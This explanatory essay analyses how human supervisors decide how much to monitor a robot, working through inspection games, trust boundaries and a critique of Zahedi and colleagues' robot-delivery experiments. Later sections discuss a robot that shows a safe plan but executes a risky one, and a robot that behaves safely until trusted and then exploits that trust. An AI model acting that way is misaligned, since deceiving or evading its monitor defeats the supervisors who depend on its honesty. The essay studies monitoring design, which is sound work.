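# Risk attitudes of human supervisors: how people choose how much to monitor, and how to model it

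## What does a supervisor decide, and what can "risk-averse" mean?

A supervisor is a person responsible for another agent's work, who may watch it, stop it or leave it alone. The other agent can be an employee, a taxpayer, a factory process or a robot. Watching takes time that could be spent on other things, so every supervisor decides, by calculation or habit, how much to watch. Engineers were studying this choice by 1970, and game theorists have long treated it as a contest between an inspector and someone with a reason to break the rules. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, studied it in people supervising a robot and described some of them as risk-averse and others as risk-taking, though it is not obvious that these terms fit.

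Suppose a graduate student is responsible for the mistakes of a robot that is fetching coffee and a parcel for someone down the corridor. For the next hour, she can watch the robot, grade exam papers for pay, or do some of each. Her *monitoring intensity* is the share of the hour she spends watching. It is 0 if she only grades, 1 if she only watches, and 0.25 if she watches for fifteen minutes. (If she supervises through separate checks instead, it is the probability that she checks a given job.) Her *monitoring cost* is the time, attention and earnings she gives up by watching. If grading pays $20 an hour, the cost of watching for fifteen minutes is $5 in lost pay plus the tedium.

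### Work that reacts to a watcher, and work that does not

How much she should watch depends on what she is watching. Suppose the robot is an unreliable machine that may drop the parcel at a random moment in the hour. The chance of a drop is the same whether or not she is watching, but if she is watching she can always step in to prevent it. If the parcel is worth $120 and the chance of a drop is 15%, an hour spent grading instead of watching earns her $20 and loses $18 on average (15% of $120). She comes out $2 ahead, so if she cares only about averages, she should not watch. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is $24, and she should watch for the whole hour. Watching for part of the hour is never better than the best of these two options, because the trade-off is the same in every minute.

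In real processes, what a supervisor learned at the last look usually becomes outdated gradually. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for that case, in which the supervisor estimates how much another look is likely to improve the next control setting and waits until the improvement is large enough to justify looking. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested people on a task of this kind, though nothing in it could misbehave while unobserved. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and were penalized both for sampling it and for errors. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, including a reluctance to choose long prediction intervals even when that strategy required them.

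Now suppose the worker follows the rules when somebody is likely to be watching and cuts corners otherwise. Monitoring then both catches misconduct and discourages it. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* deals with settings where the main purpose is to discourage misconduct, and shows how to weigh the gains from extra sampling against its cost. The student can no longer use a fixed 15% chance of trouble in her calculation, because the chance now depends on how much she plans to watch.

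Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, describes the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather and calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought himself alone until he found a footprint. A person without an umbrella can use the forecast chance of rain to work out whether going out is better on average than staying in, because going out does not bring on the rain. A driver in a hurry might reason the same way about the chance of meeting the police, but police respond to speeding. The reasoning fails for the driver because the standard theory of rational choice, as the statistician Leonard Savage set it out in 1954, assumes that the states of the world are independent of what the chooser does, and police patrols are not.

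Supervisors can commit the fallacy too. A manager might conclude that watching a worker is a waste of time because the worker has hardly ever broken a rule, when her watching may be the reason the worker followed the rules.

### Risk aversion in one gamble

*Expected utility* is the usual measure for comparing options under risk. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is to the person. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In the theory, the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

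In the example of the unreliable machine with its 15% chance of a drop, the student now has $100 of her own and must pay for a ruined parcel. She chooses between watching for the whole hour and grading for the whole hour. If she watches, she ends with $100 for certain. If she grades, she has an 85% chance of ending with $120 and a 15% chance of ending with nothing, which is $102 on average. A student whose utility rises in a straight line with money grades, because $102 is more than $100.

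Suppose instead that each extra dollar means a little less to her than the last. A convenient utility function with this shape is the square root of her money. Watching now scores √100 = 10, and grading scores 0.85 × √120 + 0.15 × √0, or about 9.3. So she watches, giving up $2 on average. The gamble is worth only about $87 to her, because a certain $87 would also score 9.3. This is *risk aversion* as decision theory defines it: she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. It is a property of the curve that relates money to utility, and an observer cannot infer that curve directly from how she spends the hour.

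An observer who sees her watch the robot for sixty minutes may still call her risk-averse, and could mean several different things by it.

"Risk-averse" may be just a label for people who watch a lot. The robot study uses it this way, calling supervisors risk-averse if they watch as much as it takes to secure safe behaviour, and risk-taking (or cost-minimising) if they watch less and accept the chance of unsafe behaviour. This label can't be wrong about anyone, because it only restates what the person did.

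Or the observer may mean that her utility function is curved, like the square root above. This is a claim about why she watched, and it implies that, all else equal, the same curve should also affect her choices between lotteries and how much insurance she buys.

The observer may also mean that she was cautious because she did not know the odds. Suppose she was told only that the chance of a drop is between 5% and 25%, rather than exactly 15%. With straight-line utility, she would grade if she used the midpoint of that range. If she used 25%, grading would bring her $90 on average, less than the certain $100 from watching, so she would watch. Economists call this caution *ambiguity aversion*. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion,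 whichever colour wins. The prizes are identical, so the curvature of utility cannot explain the preference. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) built a model of trust in human-robot collaboration that has separate factors for ambiguity aversion and risk assessment.

This last kind of caution seems at least as plausible for a supervisor as a curved utility function, because people who oversee a new machine or colleague rarely have a reliable estimate of its or their failure rate.

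Another student watches for the full hour without being averse to anything. She thinks the chance of a drop is 20%, and at 20% watching gives the better result on average. Sheridan and Rouse considered this possibility in 1972. For some of their results, they worked out which signal would have made each participant's behaviour closest to the best strategy, and used the difference between that signal and the real one to measure how the participant had gone wrong.

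The gamble above is also simpler than most supervision, because a full hour of watching removes the danger completely and leaves a sure sum. When watching only makes a loss less likely, the supervisor can pay for it and still suffer the loss, so a curved utility function predicts heavy watching much less reliably.

### The vocabulary of games

When the worker reacts to the supervisor's monitoring, the supervisor's problem belongs to game theory. In an *inspection game*, one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the applications. In a small example with invented payoffs, the supervisor loses 1 by watching and 10 if she misses a violation. The worker gains 4 by cutting a corner unseen and loses 6 if the supervisor is watching.

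| | Supervisor watches | Supervisor does not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Worker follows the rules | worker 0, supervisor −1 | worker 0, supervisor 0 |
| Worker cuts the corner | worker −6, supervisor −1 | worker +4, supervisor −10 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that serves them best, given what the other player does. If the supervisor watches, the worker's best response is to comply. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

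No cell of the table passes that test. If the worker complies, the supervisor does better to stop watching, and then the worker cuts the corner. Once he does, she does better to watch, which makes him comply again. Von Stengel explains that circular preferences like these lead to an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where each player chooses among actions with set probabilities.

In equilibrium, each player's probability must make the other indifferent between their two options. If the supervisor watches with probability *q*, the worker gets 4 × (1 − *q*) − 6 × *q* on average from cutting the corner and 0 from complying. These are equal at *q* = 0.4. If the worker cuts the corner with probability *p*, the supervisor loses 1 for certain by watching and 10 × *p* on average by not watching. These are equal at *p* = 0.1. So the supervisor watches 40% of the time and the worker cuts the corner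 10% of the time.

The odd thing is whose payoffs produced which number. The supervisor's 40% comes entirely from the worker's gains and losses, and the worker's 10% entirely from hers. Tsebelis makes much of this. Raise the penalty for getting caught from 6 to 12, and the worker goes on cheating 10% of the time while the supervisor relaxes to 25%. It applies equally to the supervisor's own feelings about loss. If she comes to dread a missed violation twice as much, so that it counts as 20, her equilibrium rate of watching stays at 40% and the worker's rate of cheating falls to 5%. Anyone hoping to read a supervisor's attitude to risk from how much she watches should find that worrying, at least where the players are near equilibrium. (Tsebelis concedes that a stiffer penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust.)

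The supervisor does better if she can announce a rate of watching and stick to it. If she announces 41%, the worker's best choice is to comply every time, and the supervisor's average cost falls from 1 to 0.41. Von Stengel calls this "inspector leadership", and shows that it raises the inspector's payoff in the longer games he analyses, where a limited number of inspections has to cover many periods.

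So far each player has known the other's payoffs. A *Bayesian game*, a framework the economist John Harsanyi developed in 1967 and 1968, drops that assumption. Each player has a *type*, meaning private characteristics such as payoffs or beliefs. Players know their own type, assign probabilities to the others' types, and choose what is best on average given those probabilities. Suppose some supervisors are strict and stop the worker who cuts the corner, while others are lenient and let it pass. A worker who is certain to be watched, but doesn't know by which kind of supervisor, gains on average from cutting the corner as long as fewer than 40% of supervisors are strict. The modeler chooses what a type represents, which could also be the failure rate a supervisor believes in or the curvature of her utility function.

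Zahedi and colleagues first posted the robot study in 2019. The same three researchers presented a short version at a robotics workshop in 2021, *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati), which describes people without assistance as either "too risk-averse" or "too risk-taking". The labels return in Zahedi's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, and a journal version of the study, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati), followed in February 2025. In the workshop version, the researchers concluded that earlier work on robot planning was wrong to assume a supervisor who watches all the time, and that supervisors could use software to suggest how much to watch. In the fuller text, they also concluded that the split between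 the two groups justifies modelling the human as a player of uncertain type in a Bayesian game. That step is harder to follow, because the types in their game are strict and lenient supervisors, who differ over which of the robot's plans they find acceptable, and either type could watch a little or a lot.

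## How much monitoring keeps a robot to the safe plan?

In the study by Zahedi and colleagues, a robot has to bring an employee a cup of coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. It can deliver the coffee first, then go back along a corridor for the parcel. Or it can carry both on one tray, which shortens the route but risks spilling the coffee and ruining the parcel.

Strict supervisors would object to the shared tray, and lenient ones would not mind. The robot knows what objections a supervisor might have, but not which of them its own supervisor holds. The *safe plan* is to make two trips, which every possible supervisor would accept. The *risky plan* is to use one tray, which is less work for the robot but acceptable only to lenient supervisors.

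The researchers explain that a robot may cut corners because it has more than one person to satisfy, or other jobs waiting, and so gains by finishing with less effort. In one of their examples, the supervisor of a ride-sharing car wants the shortest route, while the passenger wants to avoid hills.

The supervisor can check the robot's plan before it sets off, watch the robot carry the plan out, or do neither. If she checks or watches and sees something unacceptable, she stops the robot and makes it follow the safe plan. If she does neither and the robot uses one tray, she finds out afterwards and takes the blame.

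### The costs and the payoffs

The researchers put a number on each thing that could go wrong or take effort. For a strict supervisor, the numbers are these.

| Cost | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: making the plan | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Robot: carrying it out | 14 | 10 in full; 3 if she stops it on the way; 0 if she rejects the plan beforehand |
| Robot: failing to reach the goal | 0 | 20 if she stops it |
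| Supervisor: checking the plan | 0.95 | 0.885 |
| Supervisor: watching the execution | 8 | 1.5, because she stops it at the tray |
| Supervisor: inconvenience of stopping it | 0 | 0.95 after a plan check; 8 after watching |
| Supervisor: a violation she failed to notice | 0 | 20 |

Some of these values have a basis outside the researchers' judgement. The 14 and the 10 came from a planning program called Fast Downward, and could stand for fuel. The cost of making each plan is the program's running time, 0.19 seconds for the safe plan and 0.177 for the risky one, multiplied by 20. The supervisor's cost of checking each plan is the same time multiplied by 5, because the researchers reasoned that a plan that took longer to make will take longer to check. The inconvenience of stopping the robot equals the cost of overseeing the safe plan that the robot must then carry out.

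*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), an earlier version of the study, adds up the costs in each situation to get the payoffs.

| | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the safe plan | robot −17.80, supervisor −0.95 | robot −17.80, supervisor −8 | robot −17.80, supervisor 0 |
| Robot takes the risky plan | robot −23.54, supervisor −1.835 | robot −26.54, supervisor −9.5 | robot −13.54, supervisor −20 |

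Suppose the robot takes the safe plan and the supervisor doesn't monitor. She has no reason to change, but the robot can raise its payoff from −17.80 to −13.54 by switching to the risky plan. If it does, she loses 20 unless she checks the plan, which reduces her loss to 1.835. Once she checks, the robot gets −23.54 and would do better with the safe plan. When it switches back, she loses 0.95 by checking and gains nothing, so she stops, and the cycle repeats.

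The two cells in the middle column are no more stable. If she is watching a robot that takes the safe plan, she would save 8 by not watching. If she is watching one that takes the risky plan, the robot would gain by switching to the safe plan. So in every cell at least one of them wants to change, which means that the game has no pure equilibrium, that is, no Nash equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain. (With a lenient supervisor it does have one. The robot uses the shared tray, nobody monitors, and nobody minds.)

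These payoffs also imply that a strict supervisor should never watch the robot carry out its plan, because checking the plan is better for her whichever plan it takes. If the plan is safe, she loses 8 by watching and 0.95 by checking. If it is risky, she loses 9.5 by watching and 1.835 by checking.

### The trust boundary

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, like the small inspection game in the previous section. With the payoffs above, the supervisor checks 42.6% of plans at this equilibrium, and the robot takes the risky plan about 5% of the time. The researchers do not want this equilibrium, because a robot that takes the risky plan even occasionally cannot guarantee safety to every supervisor.

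They ask instead how much monitoring would make the safe plan the robot's better choice every time. Let *qE* be the probability that the supervisor watches the execution and *qN* the probability that she does neither, so that she checks the plan with the remaining probability, 1 − *qE* − *qN*. The safe plan gives the robot −17.80 whatever she does. The risky plan gives it, on average,

−23.54 × (1 − *qE* − *qN*) − 26.54 × *qE* − 13.54 × *qN*,

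which simplifies to −23.54 + 10*qN* − 3*qE*. The safe plan is better for the robot when this is below −17.80, or in other words when

10*qN* − 3*qE* < 5.74.

The *trust boundary* is the line where the two sides are equal. It separates the cases where the robot does better with the safe plan from those where it does better with the risky one.

The same condition can be stated in terms of the robot's gains and losses. The risky plan saves the robot 4.26 (17.80 − 13.54) if the supervisor doesn't look. Compared with going unobserved, the robot loses 10 if she checks the plan and 13 if she watches the execution. The risky plan is therefore worse for the robot when 10 times the probability of a plan check plus 13 times the probability of watching is more than 4.26.

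A supervisor who only watches the execution must therefore do so with a probability above 4.26 ÷ 13, or about 0.328, and one who only checks plans needs a probability above 4.26 ÷ 10, or 0.426. Zahedi and colleagues use 0.327, or 19.62 minutes of each hour, as the best monitoring strategy in their experiments. They seem to have truncated the number rather than rounded it. At 0.327 the robot would still do slightly better with the risky plan, averaging −17.791 against −17.80 for the safe one, but the difference is far too small to matter in practice.

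The condition, like the equilibrium rate of watching in the small inspection game, does not depend on the supervisor's own costs, so her dread of blame does not move the boundary.

### The cheapest way to stay on the safe side

The supervisor's costs do matter when she chooses a point on the boundary. Zahedi and colleagues say that her best strategy lies on it but do not give her cost at each point, which can be calculated from their payoffs. As long as the robot takes the safe plan, her cost is 8 each time she watches and 0.95 each time she checks a plan.

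| Strategy | Supervisor's average cost |
|---|---|
| Always watch the execution | 8 |
| Watch with probability 0.328 | 2.62 |
| Always check the plan | 0.95 |
| Check the plan with probability 0.426 | 0.40 |

Mixing the two kinds of monitoring doesn't help. Watching the robot deters it slightly more than checking its plan does (13 against 10), but burdens the supervisor more than eight times as much. The least burdensome point on the boundary is therefore where she only checks plans.

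This undercuts the researchers' objection to earlier work on robot planning, some of which assumed a supervisor who always looks at the plan and some one who always watches the motion. They are right that a supervisor can do better than either. But by the study's own numbers, a supervisor who always checks the plan, as some of the earlier work assumed, loses 0.95, while one who follows the 0.327 benchmark by watching the execution loses 2.62, nearly three times as much.

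The benchmark of 0.327 assumes that all monitoring is watching the robot execute the plan. The researchers had merged checking the plan and watching the execution into one action, "monitor the robot", because few of their participants had experience as professional supervisors. If all the monitoring were plan checks, the benchmark would be 0.426, or about 25.6 minutes of the hour. A participant who monitored for 22 minutes would be doing more than necessary by the first benchmark but too little by the second.

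The benchmark also treats a probability as a share of time. In the game, the supervisor watches the execution with probability 0.327, and if she watches, she is sure to see the shared tray. A person who watches for twenty minutes of an hour has a one-in-three chance of seeing the robot load the tray, but only if the robot cannot predict which twenty minutes she will choose. If she always watches the first twenty minutes and the robot knows this, it can load the tray after that.

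### Why the supervisor has to commit

According to the trust boundary, if the supervisor checks 43% of plans, the robot will always take the safe plan. This outcome is not an equilibrium when both choose at the same time, because if she is sure that the robot will take the safe plan, her best response is to stop checking and save the 0.95. The outcome can last only if the robot knows the stated checking probability before it chooses and correctly believes that she will keep to it.

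Sengupta and colleagues say little about how much monitoring keeps a robot to the safe plan. They compare the supervisor to parents who may come home at any moment while their child is supposed to be studying. The child stays away from the television for fear that they will return. That seems right but incomplete, because the child's choice depends on what the child believes about the parents' habits, and a child who has never been left alone before has little evidence about them.

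The missing step is inspector leadership, which game theorists had analysed decades before. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, considered an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspector moves first because the other player has promised to do his duty and so cannot counter by threatening to break that promise. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats this kind of leadership as natural for inspection problems in general.

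Von Stengel shows how much an inspector gains by moving first in a game where each player has two options. Under certain conditions, she commits to the same probability of inspecting that she would have used in the simultaneous game, and only the other player's behaviour changes. The robot game meets these conditions if we leave out the option of watching, which a strict supervisor should never use.

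| | Both choose at the same time | Supervisor commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor checks the plan | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Robot takes the risky plan | 5% | never |
| Supervisor's average cost | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Robot's average payoff | −17.80 | −17.80 |

So commitment cuts her cost by more than half without making the robot any worse off. In practice she would announce a monitoring rate slightly above 42.6%, say 43%, so that the robot strictly prefers the safe plan. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

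The harder question is how a supervisor can make her commitment credible. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether the inspector inspects, with odds the other player can verify. A supervisor of robots could have a program do the same job. Without something like it, she has to rely on her own discipline to keep checking, even though, if the commitment works, every check finds a safe plan and looks like a waste of 0.95.

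She also needs enough checks to last until the work ends. In von Stengel's longer games, where inspections are limited, the other player complies with a committed inspector as long as at least one inspection remains. After the last inspection, he violates in every period until he has used up his intended violations or the game ends. Similarly, a supervisor who promises to check 43% of plans but has time for only ten checks will protect the jobs up to the tenth check and none after it.

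### How much depends on the robot in the model

The robot in the game always chooses whichever plan gives it the higher payoff at the current monitoring probability, however slight the difference. The supervisor's cost therefore jumps at the boundary where the robot switches plans. If she checks 43% of plans, the robot takes the safe plan and her average cost is 0.41. If she checks 42%, it takes the risky plan and her average cost is about 12.4, nearly all of it from violations she missed. Checking every plan would raise her average cost to only about half a unit above the minimum, so a supervisor who isn't certain where the boundary lies has good reason to check well above her best estimate of it.

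Real machines and workers respond less exactly. Suppose the robot takes the risky plan on some fixed share of jobs, by mistake or because it has misjudged the monitoring rate, and checking more often doesn't change that share. If the share is above about 5%, checking every plan has the lowest average cost, so the supervisor does best to do so even if she isn't averse to risk. The researchers note that if the monitored agent is not a robot, the model would have to account for its irrationality and limited ability to calculate.

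The game also assumes that the supervisor notices every problem in the plans she checks. *Evolutionary Inspection and Corruption Games* (2016) calls this assumption "obviously naive" for inspections in general, and adds a probability that an inspection detects a violation. Adding the same probability to the robot game raises the share of plans she has to check. If she spots the shared tray in 80% of the checked plans that contain it, she has to check 53% of plans rather than 43%. If she spots it less than 42.6% of the time, the robot does better with the risky plan even when she checks every plan.

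The result depends even more on the robot's honesty. The researchers assume that the robot carries out the plan it shows the supervisor and cannot switch plans once it has started. Zahedi keeps both assumptions in her thesis. Plan checks are effective at low cost only because of these assumptions. If a robot could present the two-trip plan and then use one tray, checking plans would not deter it, and the supervisor would have to watch it work. If the deception carried no extra penalty for the robot, the supervisor's lowest-cost safe strategy would be to watch with probability 0.328, at a cost of 2.62 instead of 0.40. The benchmark of 0.327 therefore makes more sense for a robot that might lie, though the researchers rule out such a robot.

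The game lasts a single round, so the robot can't learn the monitoring probability from past checks and somebody must tell it. Over many rounds it could estimate the rate, which would help a supervisor who sticks to her rate and hurt one who drifts. Zahedi and colleagues say that their method of finding the boundary still works in repeated settings if the model includes changes in trust. But they also describe a robot that behaves safely until the supervisor stops looking, then exploits her trust when the stakes are high. In a later chapter of her thesis, Zahedi proposes a milder version as a design. The robot first builds trust by doing what the person expects, then uses that trust to follow plans that are better by its own model. A supervisor who is truly committed to a rate is safe from the exploitative version because good behaviour doesn't lower her rate, but this also means she can't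 monitor less once a robot has proved reliable.

The position of the boundary depends on numbers the researchers chose. The most important is the robot's penalty for failing to reach its goal. They set it at 20, twice the cost of carrying out the risky plan, but the coffee-and-parcel example doesn't require that ratio. Other penalties give quite different benchmarks.

| Robot's penalty when she stops it | Watching needed, if she only watches | Checks needed, if she only checks plans |
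|---|---|---|
| 15 | 53% | 85% |
| 20 (the study's value) | 33% | 43% |
| 30 | 19% | 21% |
| 40 | 13% | 14% |

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the building. The safe plan takes the robot along the corridor two extra times, so a longer corridor increases the risky plan's advantage. If the second trip cost the robot 2 units more, the supervisor would have to check 63% of plans. Finding each plan's exact cost could take too much computing in larger problems, so the researchers suggest solving a simplified version and accept that the resulting strategy may not be the best one. An error that led the supervisor to check too often would cost her little, but checking slightly less than needed to keep the robot to the safe plan would cost her about 12 units a job.

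The calculation also assumes the robot is certain that its supervisor is strict, although the example gives only a 50% chance of that. A robot that thinks its supervisor might be lenient expects to lose less from being watched, so it would take more monitoring to keep it to the safe plan.

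## How much did people monitor in the robot-delivery experiments?

A supervisor who already monitors about the right amount doesn't need a calculated trust boundary. Zahedi and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. In the first, they looked at how much people monitor without help, and in the second, they told half the participants the best strategy. They expected people without help to do worse than the best strategy but not to monitor all the time, and they expected people to follow the best strategy when told it.

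### An hour of watching or grading

The 32 participants in the first experiment were engineering graduate students at Arizona State University, aged 20 to 40. Each played a student in a robotics department who had one hour to watch the delivery robot, grade exam papers for pay, or do both. They read the instructions on a web page, typed in how they would split the hour, and saw how much money that split would earn. They did this five times. The robot's choice in each trial depended only on that trial's split, so a participant who had watched too little could start afresh in the next one.

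Participants did not watch a robot or grade a paper, and the researchers mention no payment based on the results. A participant who was fined $200 lost no real money, and one who chose to watch for fifty minutes did not have to spend that time watching.

According to the rules in an appendix to Zahedi's thesis, a participant could grade up to 200 papers at $1 each, and faced a $200 fine if she watched too little and the robot did something bad. A participant who watched for the recommended 32.7% of the hour would have time to earn $134.60. But the appendix also gives $173.84 as the most that anyone could earn. To earn that much from grading alone, a participant could watch for only about 13% of the hour, which is far too little to keep the robot to the safe plan.

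The higher figure exactly fits a different rule, in which a participant starts with $200 and a full hour of watching costs $80. Watching for 0.327 of an hour then costs $26.16 and leaves $173.84. In the game, the supervisor loses 8 by watching and 20 by missing a violation, and the $80 and the $200 fine are ten times those amounts. The web page probably calculated earnings this way. If it did, heavy watching cost participants much less than it would have under the printed rules.

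| Share of the hour spent watching | Earnings by the printed rules | Earnings if an hour of watching costs $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (and fined) | $0 | $0 |
| 0.327 | $134.60 | $173.84 |
| 0.50 | $100 | $160 |
| 0.75 | $50 | $140 |
| 1 | $0 | $120 |

Under the printed rules, someone who watched for 45 minutes earned about $85 less than they would have with the best split, but under the other rules they earned only about $34 less.

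It is also unclear how participants could have known the boundary. The researchers told them what they would gain or lose under each of the robot's plans, and warned that the robot might take the cheaper, riskier plan depending on how long they watched. Zahedi and colleagues say a participant could work out the boundary, 0.327, from the page. That seems doubtful, because the boundary depends on the robot's gains and losses, and the researchers mention showing participants only their own. Unless the page also gave the robot's payoffs, participants could find the boundary only by trying a split and seeing what happened.

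### The first trial

In the first trial, 18 of the 32 participants watched enough to secure the safe plan but gave up grading money to do it. The researchers call these participants risk-averse. Another 9 spent more of the hour grading in the hope of earning more, but earned less because the robot took the risky plan. The remaining 5 came close to 0.327.

Those 5 may have calculated the answer from the payoffs, as the researchers say, or they may have picked twenty minutes simply because it is a round number. Twenty minutes is a third of an hour, which is just above the boundary.

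The researchers give no cut-off between the near-optimal and risk-averse groups, so it is unclear which group a participant who chose 25 minutes would belong to. The evidence that people tended to monitor too much is also fairly weak. If each of the 27 people who missed the optimum had been equally likely to monitor too much or too little, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would still occur about 12% of the time.

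Zahedi's appendix describes the instructions, rules and feedback for both experiments. It mentions no lottery choices, insurance decisions or risk questionnaire that could test the "risk-averse" label. The researchers also don't report asking participants how much monitoring they thought the robot needed. The results therefore show how much people said they would monitor, with no second measurement for comparison.

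### What five rounds of feedback changed

In the first two trials, participants' answers ranged from hardly any monitoring to nearly the whole hour. By the last two, few answers were below 0.25 or above 0.75.

The researchers described this narrowing in two ways. In the 2021 workshop paper, Sengupta and colleagues wrote that the late answers were "clustered around the optimal decision boundary". In the fuller text, Zahedi and colleagues wrote only that the answers were clustered more densely, and they added a statistical test of the final trial. The participants' choices differed significantly from 0.327 (p = 0.0052), meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if people like these averaged 0.327.

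Both descriptions can be right. Answers between 0.25 and 0.75 surround the boundary, but that range extends more than five times as far above it as below. If the answers were spread fairly evenly, their average would be near 0.5, or thirty minutes instead of twenty. The typical participant was therefore probably still watching too much after five rounds of feedback.

Zahedi and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that people tend to monitor too little. Their evidence is a chart of each participant's average earnings against how much those earnings varied. Five participants, who began above the boundary and then cautiously reduced their monitoring, had high and steady earnings. Another 15 also had high average earnings, but their earnings varied a lot because they sometimes cut their monitoring so far that the robot took the risky plan and they lost heavily. The researchers say little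 about the other 12.

The 15 do show that people who try to save time can cut monitoring too far. But a trial below the boundary earned zero or less, so a participant with a high average must have been above the boundary in most trials. And if participants could locate the boundary only by trying out splits, they had to cross it at least once. A few failed attempts to save time by people who usually watched enough are weak evidence for a general tendency to watch too little, especially when twice as many people started out watching too much as too little.

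In her thesis, Zahedi also uses survival analysis to track the share of participants who had not yet chosen a split within 0.05 of the optimum. After the fourth trial that share was around 45%, and she concludes that participants' chances of getting close remained low.

The other 55% or so had come that close at least once. Someone who entered four random splits would do so about 34% of the time, so the participants did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The measure is also generous, because the window runs from about 17 to 23 minutes. A participant who chose 18 minutes therefore counts as a success, even though the robot would have taken the risky plan.

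### How participants explained their choices

Thirty participants answered a question about how they had chosen their strategies. Most recognised that the less they watched, the more likely the robot was to do something unsafe. Twelve saw the task as an optimisation problem, and the others relied on trial and error. Only 5 people came near the optimum in the first trial, so most of the 12 evidently had not solved the problem at that point.

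The researchers also asked whether participants would consider using an algorithm that suggested an optimal strategy. Of the 31 who answered, 24 said yes, and they said they expected the software to be faster and to help them get the most out of the hour. Three would use it if it only made suggestions, one would need it only for large problems, and one would trust it only if the developer had a strong background in mathematics.

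Zahedi reports that 24 out of 31 is significantly more than half (p = 0.003). This is true but not very informative, because people were told in the question itself that the strategy was optimal, which made it hard to say no. The second experiment was a better test of whether people would act on the advice.

### Telling people the answer

The second experiment, with 26 students at the same university, used a simulation in which participants actually had to watch the robot. The robot moved across a map one step at a time, and participants clicked to see each step. The safe plan took 29 steps and the risky plan took 22. In each of the seven rounds, participants could leave the robot at any point and label images for points instead, but they could not go back to watching until the next round.

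The 0.327 benchmark is about 9.5 of 29 steps, which the researchers rounded up to 10. They told 13 participants that an algorithm recommended watching for 10 steps, and that they were free to ignore it. The other 13 did the same task without the recommendation. The researchers say they divided the participants in half, but don't say whether the split was random.

Both groups knew that the robot would behave safely if they watched it long enough, and that otherwise it might take the risky plan in the current round and the next. They scored points as follows.

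| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The participant watches the whole time and the robot takes the safe plan | 0 |
| The participant labels images the whole time | +200 |
| The participant watches too little and the robot takes the risky plan | −200 |
| The participant watches enough, but the robot takes the risky plan because she watched too little in the previous round | −40 |
| The participant switches to labelling partway through | 200 × steps left ÷ total steps |

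A participant who watched too little kept her points for labelling but was fined 200. In an example from Zahedi's appendix, a participant watches for 9 steps, earns 137.93 points for labelling, and finishes the round with −62.07 after the fine. Watching for one more step would have left her with 131.03. Stopping one step short of the best strategy was therefore worse than not watching at all, which left a participant with zero after the fine, the same as watching to the end.

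In these experiments, every participant watched from the first step, and the robot responded to how many steps they watched. In the game, by contrast, the supervisor has to watch unpredictably. Without advice, participants had to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 29.

Each participant received $5 for taking part, plus 60 cents for every 100 points. Perfect play over seven rounds earned 917 points, a bonus of about $5.50. Participants had real money at stake this time, but not much. Watching for 15 steps instead of 10 cost a participant about 20 cents a round.

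Participants kept the full $5 even if their points total was negative, which favoured gambling. A participant whose total was well below zero with one round left could look away early at no risk to her pay. A supervisor responsible for a real parcel has no such protection, so the experiment may have encouraged people to watch less than they would at work.

### What the advice did

Over all seven rounds, the advised and unadvised groups monitored differently (p = 0.0145), and Zahedi and colleagues report that the advised group's choices were closer to 10 steps. In the final round, the unadvised group's choices still differed significantly from 10 steps (p = 0.004), while the advised group's did not (p = 0.279).

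A group of 13 can fail to differ significantly from a target just because the group is small. Zahedi therefore adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the average is close enough to the target, in this case within 2.5 steps of 10. The 90% confidence interval for the advised group's average in the final round ran from 1.3 steps below 10 to 2.4 steps above it, so the average counts as equivalent to the target.

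That is reasonable evidence that the advised group averaged close to 10, but weaker evidence about individual participants. If Zahedi used the standard formula for 13 people, an interval that wide means that their choices had a standard deviation of about 3.7 steps around an average of about 10.5. Choices can't be that spread out around that average unless some are below 10. So even in the seventh round, at least one advised participant watched too little to keep the robot safe, despite having been given the answer.

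The limits of the test are also symmetrical, although watching too much and watching too little have different consequences. A participant who watches for two or three steps too many loses less than 21 points, while one who watches for two or three too few incurs the fine.

The t values Zahedi prints beside these results can't be right. She gives 1.78 for both groups in the final round, but their p-values are 0.004 and 0.279, and one t value can't produce both. The standard cut-off for significance in a one-tailed test on 13 people is 1.78. The 1.71 she gives for the comparison between the groups is the corresponding cut-off for 26 people. The same 1.71 appears beside the final-trial result from the first experiment, which had 32 participants. She seems to have copied the cut-offs in place of the calculated t values. The p-values may still be correct, and the confidence interval roughly agrees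 with the 0.279, but a reader can't recalculate the other p-values from what she reports.

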